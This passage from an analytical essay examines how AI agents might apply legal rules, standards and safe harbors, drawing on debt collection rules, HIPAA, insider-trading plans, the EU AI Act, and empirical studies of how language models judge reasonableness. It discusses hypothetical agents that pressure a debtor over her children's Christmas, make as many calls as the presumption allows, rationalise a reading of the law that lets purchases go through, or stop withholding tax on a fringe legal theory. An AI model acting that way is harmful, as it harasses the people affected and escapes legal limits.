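| Talks to her on Friday and calls again on Monday | Violates | She had asked for information, and the agent called to provide it |

The commentary does not give these facts any fixed weight, so nobody can calculate whether six calls on one Friday are enough to rebut the presumption. The Montana justices found a similar problem with a list of factors for a reasonable speed. But a collector, unlike a driver in Montana, has a number to start from, and it can be fairly confident of winning if it has made seven well-spaced calls to someone who never objected.

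The ban also depends on an "intent to annoy, abuse, or harass", which is hard to find in an AI agent. The CFPB largely avoids the problem in its commentary by assuming that collectors intend the natural consequences of their actions. Ayres and Balkin propose a similar approach for AI systems in general.

Some calls beyond the limit are useful. Suppose the agent talks to the woman on Friday and learns on Monday that her latest instalment has failed. The creditor will charge a late fee unless she pays by Tuesday. A warning call on Monday would trigger the presumption of a violation, but under the commentary the company may be able to rebut it, because the matter is urgent and the company does not control the fee. The company cannot rely on those reasons if it calls about a "one-time only" discount that it could have offered all month. The agent can tell the two cases apart by finding out who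 controls the deadline.

Regulation F was still in force in the official Code of Federal Regulations (2025). The CFPB's list of planned rules contains no change to the call limits, although the agency may change which debt collectors it supervises, according to Consumer Finance Monitor's *CFPB Releases Semiannual Regulatory Agenda* (2026). The list was published in July 2026 but covers developments only up to 13 January 2026.

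### What the call limit leaves open

The seven-call presumption concerns only how often a collector telephones, but a general ban covers any conduct whose natural consequence is to harass, oppress or abuse someone. The CFPB gives the example of a collector that sends numerous unsolicited texts every day for several days. This probably violates the general ban even if it breaks no specific provision, though the commentary doesn't give a maximum number of texts. In another example, a collector makes seven unanswered calls in a week and also sends several emails. The calls and emails might each be lawful alone, but together they probably amount to harassment. An agent that has counted its calls correctly therefore still has to consider the combined effect of those calls and its other messages.

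Regulation F also lists conduct that always violates the law. The law professor Susan Morse (2016) named such provisions "sure shipwrecks" in *Safe Harbors, Sure Shipwrecks*. A collector must not threaten violence, publish a list of people who refuse to pay, or keep calling someone who has said "stop calling". The last ban has narrow exceptions. For example, if that person later calls the collector, the collector may respond once by telephone.

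An agent can follow most of these bans without evaluating anything, and it might do so more reliably than people. CU Times' *CFPB Report Flags Widespread Debt Collection Violations as Bureau's Future Uncertain* (2025) reports that CFPB examiners found collectors who kept calling or texting after consumers had opted out. But even a list of fixed prohibitions can contain a standard. For example, the ban on obscene and profane language also covers language whose natural consequence is to abuse the hearer or reader.

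Tone is harder to judge. The agent might call the woman twice in a week, well within the call limit, use no obscene words, and remark in a gentle voice that her children will notice if there are no presents this Christmas. Experiments might show how much the remark upsets people, but almost any honest demand for money upsets somebody. A court would have to decide how much pressure a creditor may put on a person who owes it $1,200, and it could not find the answer in the regulation or in a prediction of her distress.

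Another section of the Act prohibits "unfair or unconscionable means" of collecting a debt. It lists eight examples, including certain misuses of postdated cheques, but the list does not limit the general ban. The agent can check its plans against the eight examples, but it still has to judge whether conduct not on the list is unfair.

Complying with the federal limit also does not protect a caller under other laws. Massachusetts generally allows only two calls in seven days about a debt, so an agent that called someone in Boston three times in a week would comply with Regulation F's limit but probably break the state's. The Federal Communications Commission ruled in 2024 that an AI-generated voice counts as an "artificial" voice, and federal law often requires callers to get consent before using one.

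### Guidance and no-action letters

Regulation F binds debt collectors because Congress authorised the CFPB to make rules on debt collection, and the CFPB published a draft and considered comments before adopting it. Agencies often issue guidance without following that procedure. Guidance gives an agency's view of what the law requires, and a court can disagree with it. Companies still tend to follow it because the agency might otherwise investigate them. Some companies complain that agencies use guidance to make rules without the usual procedure. *ACA Files Lawsuit Challenging CFPB Medical Debt Guidance* (Clark, 2024) reports that a trade association of debt collectors sued the CFPB on that ground over an advisory opinion on medical debt.

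Guidance can narrow a standard considerably. Suppose the woman agrees to pay by card over the telephone, and the company wants its agent to add a $5 fee. One of the eight examples of unfair means is collecting an amount that neither the original agreement expressly authorises nor the law permits. Her card agreement does not mention a fee for paying by telephone, and no other statute prohibits one. In a 2022 advisory opinion, the CFPB rejected collectors' argument that the law "permits" whatever it doesn't prohibit. The agent could then apply a simple test and charge the fee only if her agreement or some law expressly allowed it.

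In May 2025 the CFPB withdrew that opinion along with 66 other guidance documents. The bureau gave three reasons in its notice in the Federal Register (2025): it would now issue guidance only where this was necessary and reduced compliance burdens, it was cutting back enforcement, and nobody had a strong claim to rely on documents that are generally not binding. It added that the withdrawals were "not necessarily final".

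The National Consumer Law Center (NCLC 2025), which supports consumers' lawyers, argues that the withdrawals changed little because they left the statutes, the regulations and the official commentary on Regulation F untouched. A later director can restore the documents as easily as this one withdrew them, and a judge may still find the reasoning in a withdrawn opinion persuasive. NCLC also claims that the notice criticised no specific interpretation, but a footnote criticises a 2023 opinion about fees for account information.

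NCLC's main argument holds for the $5 fee. Earlier in 2025, a federal appeals court had ruled that a mortgage company violated the Act by charging optional fees for paying online or by phone. The CFPB's withdrawal of its opinion did not change that ruling, so an agent that then started charging the fee would probably have broken the law in Florida, Georgia and Alabama, the states that court covers.

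The Supreme Court's 2024 decision in *Loper Bright*, which ended deference to agencies' readings of civil statutes, puts regulations at more risk than informal guidance. Courts had mostly deferred to readings that an agency adopted through a formal procedure, while informal guidance already had only as much influence as its reasoning deserved. Judges must now find the best reading of a statute themselves, and they leave a choice to the agency only where Congress gave the agency power to make it. Congress gave the CFPB power to make rules on debt collection, so the seven-call presumption is probably secure, but a court could still reject it.

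The debt collection statute makes CFPB advisory opinions unusually valuable because a collector that follows one in good faith is not liable for doing so, even if the CFPB later withdraws it or a court finds it wrong. This protects collectors when an opinion permits something. It did little for them in the case of the fee, because the opinion was against charging it, and a collector that charged no fee needed no protection.

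The withdrawal of permissive guidance creates a more immediate problem for an agent. In 2020 the CFPB published an opinion explaining how lenders could set up special programs for people who have trouble getting credit. In June 2026 the bureau decided to rescind the opinion because it conflicted with a new fair-lending rule, according to Bloomberg Law's *CFPB to Ax Underserved Borrower Guidance From Trump’s First Term* (2026). The rule was due to take effect in July, according to Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor's *CFPB Releases 2026 Regulatory Agenda Detailing Planned Rulemakings* (2026). A lender's agent trained on the 2020 opinion could go on designing programs that the new rule doesn't allow. The agent would need to check that guidance is still in force each time it relies on it.

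A no-action letter is narrower than general guidance. A company describes what it plans to do, and the agency's staff reply that they would not recommend enforcement if it does exactly that. If the collection company obtained a letter about sending three texts a week, its agent would have another number to follow. But the letter would protect only that company, and only from that agency, so the woman could still sue. The CFPB adopted a new policy on no-action letters in January 2025 and withdrew it with the other documents four months later.

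### Safe harbors that contain standards

A safe harbor gives more protection than Regulation F's presumption of compliance, because anyone who meets its conditions has complied and the other side cannot prove otherwise. Lawyers use the term loosely, and Congress seldom uses it. Davies (2026), in *Ebb and Flow in Safe Harbors*, found the phrase in the titles of only a handful of sections of the US Code, but found hundreds of uses in the annotations to one edition of the Code, spread over hundreds of sections. An agent that searched statutes for "safe harbor" would miss most safe harbors.

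American health privacy law offers both a safe harbor and a standard for the same task, so the two can be compared directly. Under the rules implementing the Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act (HIPAA), a hospital may share patients' records freely once nobody could reasonably use them to identify a patient. The hospital can meet this requirement by removing 18 kinds of identifiers, which is the safe harbor, or by having a qualified expert determine that the risk of identification is "very small", which is the standard.

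Suppose a hospital's agent is preparing 50,000 influenza records for researchers. If it uses the list, it deletes names, telephone numbers, email addresses and the other identifiers on it, and reduces every date of admission to the year. It may keep the first three digits of a postcode only if more than 20,000 people live in the area those digits cover. Software can do nearly all of this, but the researchers can no longer follow the epidemic from week to week. An expert might conclude that the hospital can safely keep the week of admission, which would make the records far more useful. But the expert has to decide what risk counts as very small, because the rules don't give a percentage.

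Even the list requires some judgment. Its last item covers any other unique identifying number, characteristic or code. The hospital also loses the safe harbor if it actually knows that somebody could identify a patient from the remaining information. If a record lists the patient's occupation as governor of the state, deleting her name is not enough. An agent would miss this if it searched only for names and numbers, but might notice it if it read the record the way a person does.

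The safe harbor for planned share sales contains a more demanding standard. Company directors often know unpublished news, so selling their own shares is risky. Since 2000, Rule 10b5-1 of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) has given them a defence if they trade under a plan they made before they learned the news. For example, a director might instruct her broker in January to sell 1,000 shares on the first Monday of each month, starting in June. An agent could carry out that plan without knowing anything about the company.

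Some executives abused the defence. Terren Peizer, the executive chairman of the health company Ontrak, set up trading plans after learning that the company's largest customer would probably leave, and he began selling the next trading day. A jury convicted him of insider trading in 2024. By then the SEC had made the conditions stricter. Directors and officers must now wait at least 90 days, and in some cases up to 120, after adopting a plan before making the first trade. They must also act in good faith with respect to the plan for as long as it lasts.

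The waiting period is a rule, and the agent can count the days. The good-faith condition covers abuses that no waiting period would prevent. Suppose the director persuades her company to announce bad results on a Tuesday instead of the previous Friday, so that her shares sell on Monday at the higher price. The plan is six months old and every sale follows it exactly, but she has not acted in good faith and loses the defence. An agent that only places the orders may have no way of knowing this, but one that also helps schedule the company's announcements has to consider why she wants the delay.

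The good-faith condition makes Rule 10b5-1 less predictable, but it closes loopholes that a loyal agent could otherwise search for. A safe harbor made only of rules would work best where people cannot easily change the facts to fit it.

### The EU AI Act's presumption of conformity

The European Union's AI Act uses a presumption to make its broad requirements more specific. Companies that provide systems the Act classifies as high-risk, such as those that rank job applicants, must achieve an "appropriate" level of accuracy and cybersecurity and allow effective human oversight, among other things. Under Article 40, a system that follows harmonised standards is presumed to meet the requirements those standards cover. Harmonised standards are technical specifications that, despite their name, can contain precise rules.

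European standards bodies draft a specification, and their national members comment and vote on it. The European Commission then assesses it and publishes a reference to it in the EU's *Official Journal*. A provider that follows the specification can claim the presumption only after publication, and only for the requirements the specification covers. A company selling a recruitment agent might therefore have a presumption in its favor on cybersecurity but none on human oversight. It would still have to comply with data protection law.

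In April 2026, Nannini and colleagues reported that only one of the seven main drafts, on quality management (how a company organises its work), had completed its public enquiry, when outsiders can comment. The drafts on risk management, oversight, accuracy, cybersecurity, data and bias had not reached that stage. The standards bodies aimed to finish by the end of 2026 and planned to publish six delayed drafts without a final vote if the enquiry went well.

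The requirements for high-risk systems were due to apply from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the Commission proposed to postpone them, partly because the specifications were late. In 2026 EU lawmakers agreed to move the date to 2 December 2027 for uses such as recruitment, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that other EU safety laws already cover. Until the Commission publishes the references, companies still have to interpret words like "appropriate" without the presumption.

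The finished specifications may not help much with agents. Nannini and colleagues found that, as of early 2026, the EU's AI Office had published no guidance specifically on agents. They quote the Future Society, a policy organisation, which predicted that the technical standards "will likely fail to fully address risks from agents". Agents also change as they accumulate memories and connect to new tools. Nannini and colleagues conclude that a high-risk agent cannot currently meet the Act's requirements if its behaviour drifts in ways its provider can't trace. If they are right, a provider could follow every specification when building an agent and still fall out of compliance a few months later.

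### State AI laws and risk frameworks

Some American states reward companies that follow a recognised framework for managing AI risks. The Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act, in force since January 2026, prohibits a short list of practices, such as developing AI with the intent to discriminate unlawfully. A company can avoid liability if it discovers its own violation through an internal review and "substantially complies" with a recognised framework. The Act names a framework published by the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency.

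Colorado's 2024 AI Act offered a similar reward. It required companies to use reasonable care to prevent discrimination by AI in decisions about jobs, loans and other important matters, and presumed they had done so if they completed certain steps, such as assessing the system's impact. It also gave a defence to companies that followed a recognised framework and found and corrected their own violations. The legislature postponed the law in 2025 and replaced it in 2026 before it took effect, so companies that had prepared to use the presumption could not.

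These provisions make a company's duties more specific but give its agent little guidance on how to act. Organisations that follow NIST's framework identify, measure and manage risks, but they decide how much risk to tolerate. Suppose a bank follows the framework carefully and its agent rejects a loan application because the applicant has moved house four times in three years. The framework may have led the bank to test whether such rejections fall more heavily on one ethnic group, but it doesn't specify how large a difference would be acceptable. "Substantially complies" is also a standard, and a court may have to decide how many steps a company can miss.

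Reed and colleagues found much the same stages of risk management in four areas of British and European regulation. Companies identify risks, introduce safeguards, watch for failures and then improve the safeguards. Reed and colleagues point out that a company using an AI system may not know about risks created by the developer or others in the supply chain. A bank could follow every stage conscientiously and still miss a bias that only the developer could discover.

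### Lawful conduct outside the harbor

Conduct outside a safe harbor can still be lawful. University of Texas School of Law's *Safe Harbors Aren’t Safe For All* (2025) describes Morse's example of lobbyists. If the government announces that it won't question spending of up to $10 on food and drink for an official, lobbyists will tend to spend exactly $10, whether they would otherwise have spent $6 or $14. A fixed prohibition on spending over $50 would affect only the few who wanted to spend more than that, and leave the rest to work out what is proper.

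The seven-call presumption could have both effects on a collection agent. Suppose a company is pursuing 10,000 people for one debt each, and its human staff only have time to call each person twice a week, which makes 20,000 calls. An agent can call at almost no cost, so a company that treats seven as a target could make 70,000 calls a week with the presumption in its favor every time. The CFPB chose the number when each extra call took up a human collector's time.

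But an agent that never went beyond the presumption would not make the Monday call to warn the woman about her late fee, even though she would have wanted the call and the company might well have been able to justify it. The loss may be small, because the agent could email her instead, but it is larger if she rarely reads her email.

*The Truth About Safe Harbors* (Morse, 2025) is mostly about the harm that safe harbors can do to third parties. Morse argues that this harm is especially likely when a safe harbor protects an intermediary, such as an employer or a school, that makes decisions about other people. In 2004, the Texas Education Agency told school districts that it would not flag them for an audit over special education if no more than 8.5% of their students received it. Over the next decade, the statewide share fell from 11.7% to 8.6%. Other changes may have contributed, but the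 share ended up very close to the threshold.

The Texas districts not only gave up lawful conduct but also risked breaking the law. Federal law required them to identify and serve every eligible child, and staying below 8.5% could mean refusing children who qualified. Staying below the threshold protected the districts from one agency's audit but could not excuse them from that duty. The Texas Education Agency dropped the policy in 2017.

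Employers can make a similar mistake with E-Verify, a federal database for checking whether a new employee may work in the United States. An employer that uses it is protected from penalties if the employee later turns out to be ineligible. Morse describes employers who refuse anyone the database does not confirm, because they would otherwise have to train staff to check other documents. This excludes people who have changed their names or whose names were misspelled, even if they have valid green cards.

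An AI agent would remove much of the cost that Morse blames for this, because it can check a green card as easily as a database entry. But if its developer trained it to treat the safe harbor as the limit of the law, a worker whom one employer rejected would gain nothing by applying to another employer that used the same agent.

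## How well language models apply legal standards

In "The Death of Rules and Standards" (2017), Anthony Casey and Anthony Niblett predicted that laws would take the form of commands tailored to each situation, which they called microdirectives. A legislature would state only an objective, such as safe roads without needless delay, and software would use data about past accidents to produce a command for each driver. A driver in fog would have little need of rules or safe harbors if her windscreen showed the fastest lawful speed for each bend. The command would be as definite as a rule, because she would see it before acting, and it would fit her situation as well as a standard could. Kaplow had imagined a rule that lists the right result for every possible case, but Casey and Niblett's software would work out each result only when somebody needed it.

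Predictions alone aren't enough to set the speed, though. Suppose a five-mile stretch takes about two minutes longer at 35 miles per hour than at 45, and the higher speed raises the risk of hitting a cyclist from one in a million trips to three in a million. Over a million trips, drivers at 45 would save about 32,000 hours and hit two more cyclists. Software can estimate both numbers, but somebody has to decide whether the time saved is worth the injuries. The software could instead predict what a jury would call reasonable, but it would need verdicts to learn from, and juries would reach fewer of them once most drivers obeyed the speed shown on the windscreen.

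Sheppard expected better technology to reduce the temptation to judge people by average conduct instead of prudence, because machines could then apply a more accepted reading, on which a community's conventions determine what is prudent. But however good the machines became, jurors who no longer decided such cases would lose a way of taking part in government. That is a strong objection to replacing juries, but it matters less for an AI agent that decides whether to salt a gym's steps, because a jury can still hear the case if somebody falls.

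### Twenty-five questions about reasonable amounts

Patel and colleagues compared language models with people by asking both for numbers, such as how many hours' notice a landlord should give before entering a flat. They took 13 questions from Tobia's study of people and added 12 on subjects such as police stops and data breaches. About half of their 500 participants said what amount would be reasonable, and the others said what would be ideal. The 26 models, released in 2024 and 2025, included Claude Opus 4.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-4.1. They asked each model every question 20 times and told it to give a number without any reasoning.

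The distribution of answers differed significantly between models and people on 23 of the 25 questions, and on 19 one group tended to give higher numbers. Most of these gaps were moderate. Only four questions had a gap so large that one group's answer exceeded the other's in at least 80% of random pairings. The two questions with no significant difference of any kind were about construction delays and about how many inappropriate comments a colleague can make before somebody should report them.

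Patel and colleagues conclude that the models track human judgments fairly well and that no typical model answer was wildly different from the human one. The models do seem to track human judgments fairly well on most of the questions, but some of their median answers, especially the one about immigrants, look wildly different from the human ones.

| Question | People's median | Models' median |
|---|---|---|
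| Length of a police traffic stop | 12 minutes | 15 minutes |
| Wait before a criminal trial | 6 weeks | 12 weeks |
| Detention of an immigrant for removal from the country | 10 days | 90 days |
| Share of a carmaker's profits spent on extra safety features | 15% | 5% |
| Chance that a company liable for pollution will pollute again | 50% | 30% |
| Ban on a former employee working for competitors | 6 months | 12 months |

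All six gaps favor governments or companies. The researchers call this tilt only suggestive, because they did not write the questions to detect it. Some of it may come from what the models learned about the law. American immigration law generally gives the government 90 days to remove someone after a final order, so a model that answers 90 may be repeating the statute. If so, the models were closer to the law than the people were. But no statute requires carmakers to spend 5% of their profits on extra safety features, so this explanation can't account for every gap.

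On most questions, the models also agreed with one another more than people did. Nearly all of them gave 24 hours for the landlord's notice. For the price of a permit to demonstrate in a park, at least half of the model answers were exactly $50, while the typical person's answer was $75 away from the human median. Patel and colleagues describe this uniformity as treating a standard like a rule. A city's agent that always charged $50 would be predictable, but it might charge the same for a vigil of twelve people as for a march of ten thousand. The models varied more than people did on the detention of immigrants, where the typical distance from the median was 60 days among the models and 8 among people.

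Across all 25 questions, the models' answers resembled those of men, white people, people aged 45 or over and graduates slightly more than those of people outside each group. The gap was widest for education, with similarity scores of 0.706 for graduates and 0.687 for people without a bachelor's degree (1 would mean an identical pattern). The researchers report these differences as statistically significant, but they tested them on thousands of simulated sets of answers, and with enough simulations almost any difference becomes significant.

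The survey measured the models' immediate answers to questions that left out most of the facts a court would want. An agent at work would have more of those facts, such as the size of the demonstration, and could reason before answering.

### Whether models respond to the facts that move jurors

A model might give the same answers as most people but for different reasons. Arbel (2025), in *The Generative Reasonable Person*, checked for this by repeating Jaeger's negligence experiment with twelve models, some open and some proprietary. He had the models play invented people, such as a 61-year-old Hispanic homeowner who leans Democrat. Each session began with no memory of the others, so he could randomly assign different versions of an accident, as in a study of people, and a model could not adjust its answer in one session to match its answer in another. The experiment produced 5,595 usable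 responses.

When Jaeger's participants learned that most people take the precaution the defendant had left out, their ratings of negligence rose by about 5 points on a 21-point scale. The models' ratings moved in the same direction, though for some models the change was too small to rule out chance. In the model closest to the human result, ratings rose by 2.6 points. The cost of the precaution had no significant effect on the ratings of either the participants or the models, even though the models' training data probably included textbooks and judgments that discuss cost at length.

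Arbel infers that models are better at identifying which facts matter to ordinary people than at estimating how much each one matters. In a close case, the weight given to a fact can decide the outcome. Suppose a jury finds negligence at a score of 11 or higher, and a gym that leaves its steps icy would score 7 if few gyms used salt. If most gyms use it, the human score rises to 12 and the gym loses. The model's score rises only to 9.6, which is below the threshold, so an agent that relied on it would not salt the steps.

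An agent that matched people more closely could still make mistakes. For example, if it copied jurors' reliance on custom, it could repeat the tug owners' mistake in *The T.J. Hooper*.

### Models as formalist judges

In *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran (2025) compared GPT-4o with 31 US federal judges by giving it an appeal in an invented war crimes case that the judges had decided in an earlier experiment. Versions of the case differed in how sympathetically they presented the defendant and in whether the lower court had followed precedent. Precedent strongly affected GPT-4o's decisions and sympathy did not, whereas the judges had been somewhat more lenient towards the sympathetic defendant.

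In 2026 Posner and Saran gave GPT-5 a case that 61 federal judges had considered in an experiment by Daniel Klerman and Holger Spamann. The case involved a routine car accident with connections to more than one state, and the court had to decide which state's law governed. To make that choice, the court had to apply a rule in some versions of the case and a standard in others. GPT-5 followed the law every time, while the judges followed it 52% of the time. The judges followed the law more often under the rule than under the standard, but the difference was not statistically significant.

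In those percentages, any departure from the answer the experimenters considered legally correct counts as an error, which is fair for a rule. Suppose a driver and her passenger both live in a state that caps damages, and they crash in a state that doesn't. A traditional rule applies the law of the place of the accident, so a judge who applies the cap has made a mistake. Many states instead apply the law of the state with the "most significant relationship" to the case. Under that standard, one judge might give most weight to where the two people live and another to where they crashed, and both could be using the discretion it gives them. Posner and Saran accept that departures from a standard may reflect such discretion.

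GPT-5's perfect score under the standard could therefore mean that the case had a clear answer that many judges missed, or that the case was open and the model always resolved it the same way. Repeated runs cannot distinguish these explanations, because they sample one model's tendency many times, whereas the 61 judges each applied their own view of the standard.

The University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?* describes an April 2026 lecture in which Posner discussed these experiments. He noted that law students also apply the law rigidly and asked, "Would you want law students to be judges?" He thinks models learn the "official story" in published opinions and miss the considerations that actually influence judges. Rigidity is probably less worrying in an agent that books flights than in a judge, but it is still a defect when the law requires the agent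 to consider the circumstances.

In *Law, Justice, and Artificial Intelligence*, Katz and Zamir (2026) tested what happens when a legal rule conflicts with justice in a particular case. They compared GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash with laypeople and legal professionals, including judges, in six experiments totaling about 50,000 decisions. People balanced the rule against justice. The models largely ignored justice when told to follow the law, and disregarded the rules when told to decide by justice. They were somewhat less rigid when asked to predict what a judge would decide, but still far more rigid than people.

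Supplying precedents made little difference to the models in these experiments, which seems to conflict with GPT-4o's strong response to precedent in the war crimes case. The models may already have been following the rule, so a precedent supporting the same outcome would have changed little. In the war crimes case, by contrast, the precedent was itself the law to be applied.

Katz and Zamir's result suggests that models may misapply standards, although the study was not designed to test this. Applying a ban on "unconscionable" debt collection requires considering justice. If an instruction to follow the law leads a model to set justice aside, the model may read such a ban too narrowly. The remark about a debtor's children at Christmas breaks no specific prohibition, so an agent that reads the ban this way might well make it.

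### Criminal cases and newer models

Nobody appears to have repeated the reasonableness survey or the experiments on law and justice with the models of late 2026. The nearest test is *JusticeAxis* (Tu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), which collected 256 real criminal cases from 18 countries and used 128 of them to compare models. Each model received the evidence, the relevant statutes and some comparable precedents, and had to decide the charge and the sentence. For each case, lawyers wrote one judgment that recorded the court's decision, one that applied the statute without regard to the circumstances, and one that argued from grounds the law or evidence didn't support. The researchers then measured which judgment each model's outcome was closest to.

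| Model | Closest to the court's decision | Closest to the rigid judgment | Closest to the unsupported judgment |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 | 120 | 7 | 1 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 116 | 7 | 5 |
| Grok 4.6 | 115 | 10 | 3 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 108 | 15 | 5 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 85 | 15 | 28 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 70 | 19 | 39 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 44 | 26 | 58 |

Together, the four commercial models failed to match the court's decision 53 times, and 39 of those errors were too rigid. That fits the earlier evidence of formalism, but the models were too rigid in fewer than one case in ten. Gemini 3.8 Flash's tendency towards rigidity was small enough that it could be due to chance. The three open-weight models, which anyone can download, more often erred by relying on unsupported grounds.

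Court decisions are a more demanding comparison than survey answers, because someone with authority decided each case on its facts. GPT-5.6 gave exactly the recorded sentence in 85% of cases, probably more often than a second human judge would have. Another judge might have given a different sentence without being wrong, so some of the misses may have been acceptable. The cases were public and already decided, so the model may have seen some of them in training, even though Tu and colleagues changed the names and withheld the outcomes.

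### The same question in different words

A model that applies a standard well should give the same answer however someone phrases the question. In one American case, a federal appeals judge asked a language model whether installing an in-ground trampoline counted as "landscaping" under an insurance policy. He might instead have asked whether the word covers trampolines, or whether most people would call the work landscaping, and an ordinary reader would expect similar answers.

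Abhishek Purushothama and colleagues tested several language models on questions of legal interpretation in *Not Ready for the Bench* (2025). Changing only the format of a question could produce a completely different conclusion. The models' answers correlated weakly to moderately with human judgments, depending heavily on the model and the wording. This is a serious problem for an agent because it has to describe its own situation, without a neutral question written for it. "May I call the customer again?" might get a different answer from "Would another call be harassment?"

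Jonathan Choi reached a similar view in *Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models Are Unreliable Judges*, where he asked models and people about the ordinary meaning of words. Arbel and Hoffman (2026), in *Generative Gap Filling*, used his data to defend the models. Answers from GPT-4.1, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro differed from the average human answer by about 20 to 24 percentage points. Arbel and Hoffman calculated that a typical person's answers differed from that average by 21 to 23 points, so the models were about as close to it as one person would be.

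That is a fair reply to anyone who expects a model to be less reliable than a person. It is less helpful to an agent that must estimate public opinion, because one person's answer is a poor guide to it. If 60% of people would call the trampoline landscaping, an estimate 20 points away could be 40% or 80%, and 40% would reverse the majority. Averaging the answers of 250 people would remove much of the error, but averaging 250 answers from one model would help less because they all come from the same training.

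Pruss and Allen argue in *Against AI Jurisprudence* that judges who use models as evidence of ordinary meaning still have to make the discretionary decisions that finding it requires. For example, a judge has to choose a model and decide how to word the question. Rizner, in *The AI's Philosophy of Contract*, calls the choice of model an exercise of legal judgment. An agent's developer usually makes that choice long before any dispute, without the disputed term in mind.

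Rules that companies write for AI systems cause similar problems. In *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), Luxi He and colleagues used 5,000 scenarios from a collection of real chatbot conversations to examine whether a panel of models, each interpreting a rule reasonably, would agree on how it applied. They tried two remedies borrowed from legal systems. They rewrote ambiguous rules until the interpreters disagreed less, much as an agency revises a regulation, and they told the interpreters how to read the rules, as established principles of interpretation do for courts. Both remedies made the judgments significantly more consistent.

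A developer can rewrite its own rules or instruct its models on how to interpret them. It can't rewrite the Fair Debt Collection Practices Act, so unless lawmakers amend the Act, it can only instruct a law-following agent on how to interpret it. Such instructions can lead every model to make the same mistake. If a developer told its models to read every ban narrowly, they might all agree and still miss conduct that a court would call harassment.

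### Agreement with people and legal correctness

A model's agreement with survey respondents is stronger evidence for some legal standards than for others. Juries decide negligence cases, so ordinary people's views of reasonable care are at least relevant. But jurors hear evidence, receive instructions from a judge and argue with one another before they decide, so a number someone gives in an online survey after reading one line about a wet floor is weak evidence of what a jury would do. In other areas, public opinion hardly matters. Patel and colleagues mention the antitrust ban on unreasonable restraints of trade, which doesn't depend on what ordinary people think of a merger or a pricing agreement.

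A model's judgments can also match those of people who are wrong about the law. Arbel repeated, with language models, a study by Meirav Furth-Matzkin and Roseanna Sommers about a customer who discovers a $2.99 charge that the fine print authorises, although the company had indicated otherwise both orally and in writing. Ordinary people tend to think such charges are more binding than they are. The models' judgments were closer to those of ordinary consumers than of people with elite legal training. An agent that checked a customer's bills might therefore advise her to pay a charge she could successfully contest.

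Grimmelman, Sobel and Stein (2026) argue in *Generative Misinterpretation* that experiments can't establish correctness at all, because "there is no accessible source of ground truth for legal meaning". Arbel and Hoffman responded with an experiment that has a known answer. They took real contracts, hid a clause the parties had negotiated, and asked readers to work out from the rest of the document what the missing clause provided.

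One contract was between a rapper and the agency that had arranged his concert. Readers had to decide whether the agency would keep its commission if he slipped, hurt himself and cancelled the show. The hidden clause gave the agency its full commission unless its gross negligence had caused the cancellation. A careful reader could have guessed most of this from another section, under which a cancellation did not affect the agency's right to commission.

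Each question had four possible answers, so guessing would be right 25% of the time. Ordinary readers answered about half the questions correctly, practising lawyers 59% and several large language models 88%. The models also did well on more than 100 other contracts. When the researchers changed a contract's other terms, the models' predictions changed accordingly, so the models were not just repeating common clauses. But they were nearly perfect when the hidden clause was commercially normal and right only about 60% of the time when the parties had agreed on something unusual. An agent with the same tendency would be most likely to misread a contract when its client had negotiated an unusual term.

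This is good evidence that models can infer what people agreed, which is useful for an agent performing a contract in good faith. Arbel and Hoffman acknowledge that the method is little help with questions that are "frankly normative". The experimenters could hide the answer that the rapper and his agency had written down and check the models' guesses against it. They couldn't do the same for how much pressure a debt collector may put on a woman who owes $1,200, because that question has no written answer.

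## How an agent should act when the law is unsettled

A woman asks her shopping agent to buy batteries from an online shop where she has an account. The shop's owner has announced that AI agents may not use the site. The Ninth Circuit's narrow ruling for Perplexity supports logging in, but its older *Power Ventures* decision weighs against it. The agent has to decide today whether to log in, before any court has settled whether it may.

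When the law is unsettled, a developer could have an agent act on its own reading of it, predict what a court would decide, stay inside safe harbors, ask a human lawyer, or refuse. Each policy works badly in some cases, so a sensible agent would probably use several, and its developer would have to decide when it should switch between them.

### The agent's own reading

An agent with this policy reads the statute and the judgments and acts on the interpretation it finds most convincing. It can do this even when no court has considered a similar case. It also need not copy the known faults of courts, such as jurors' habit of judging a precaution by how things turned out.

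O'Keefe and colleagues worry that an agent like this might reach "radically unorthodox legal conclusions", and that its readiness to act on them could threaten the stability of the legal order. For example, some Americans believe that wages are not income, an argument courts have rejected for decades. One person who stops paying tax for this reason does little damage, but a payroll agent that found the argument convincing might stop withholding tax for thousands of employers at once.

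It is also hard to tell an honest interpretation from a rationalization. A shopping agent trained to complete purchases, for example, may favor whichever reading of "authorization" lets a purchase go through.

The agent's reading of the law also depends partly on its designers. Kolt and colleagues list the method of interpretation among the decisions that designers have to make. A textualist agent, which follows the law's wording, might assess whether a customer's password counts as authorization. A purposivist agent, which follows the law's purpose, might assess whether buying batteries resembles the break-ins that worried Congress in 1986. Judges disagree about which method to use, so neither is a neutral default.

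### Predicting a court

Holmes gave the classic argument for prediction in "The Path of the Law" (1897). He wrote that a legal duty is "nothing but a prediction" that a court will make people suffer if they do or fail to do certain things. He illustrated this with a bad man who cares nothing for morality but wants to stay out of prison, and so wants a lawyer to predict what the courts will do.

O'Keefe and colleagues find prediction more appealing than the agent's own reading because it ties the agent to a human institution with authority to settle disputes. They add that prediction can be a reasonable way to act under uncertainty even if, as many philosophers think, Holmes was wrong about what law is.

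A law-following agent should predict how a court would rule if somebody brought the case and the court learned the facts, whereas the bad man was interested in his actual chance of losing in court. Suppose the shoe shop's agent is considering a refund claim. A court that heard the case would have a 70% chance of finding for the customer, but only one customer in 200 would sue, so the shop's chance of losing in court is 0.35%. The bad man would keep the money. The agent should use the 70%, because it is trying to find out whether the shop owes a refund, and the customer's reluctance to sue has no bearing on that.

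Putting the question that way helps a little with disputes that never reach a court. O'Keefe and colleagues note that many legal rules binding the US executive branch are unlikely ever to come before a court. Suppose a defence department agent must decide whether the president needs Congress's approval for an air strike. The agent could ask what a court would say if it agreed to hear the case, but courts usually decline such cases, so the agent would have few judgments to learn from.

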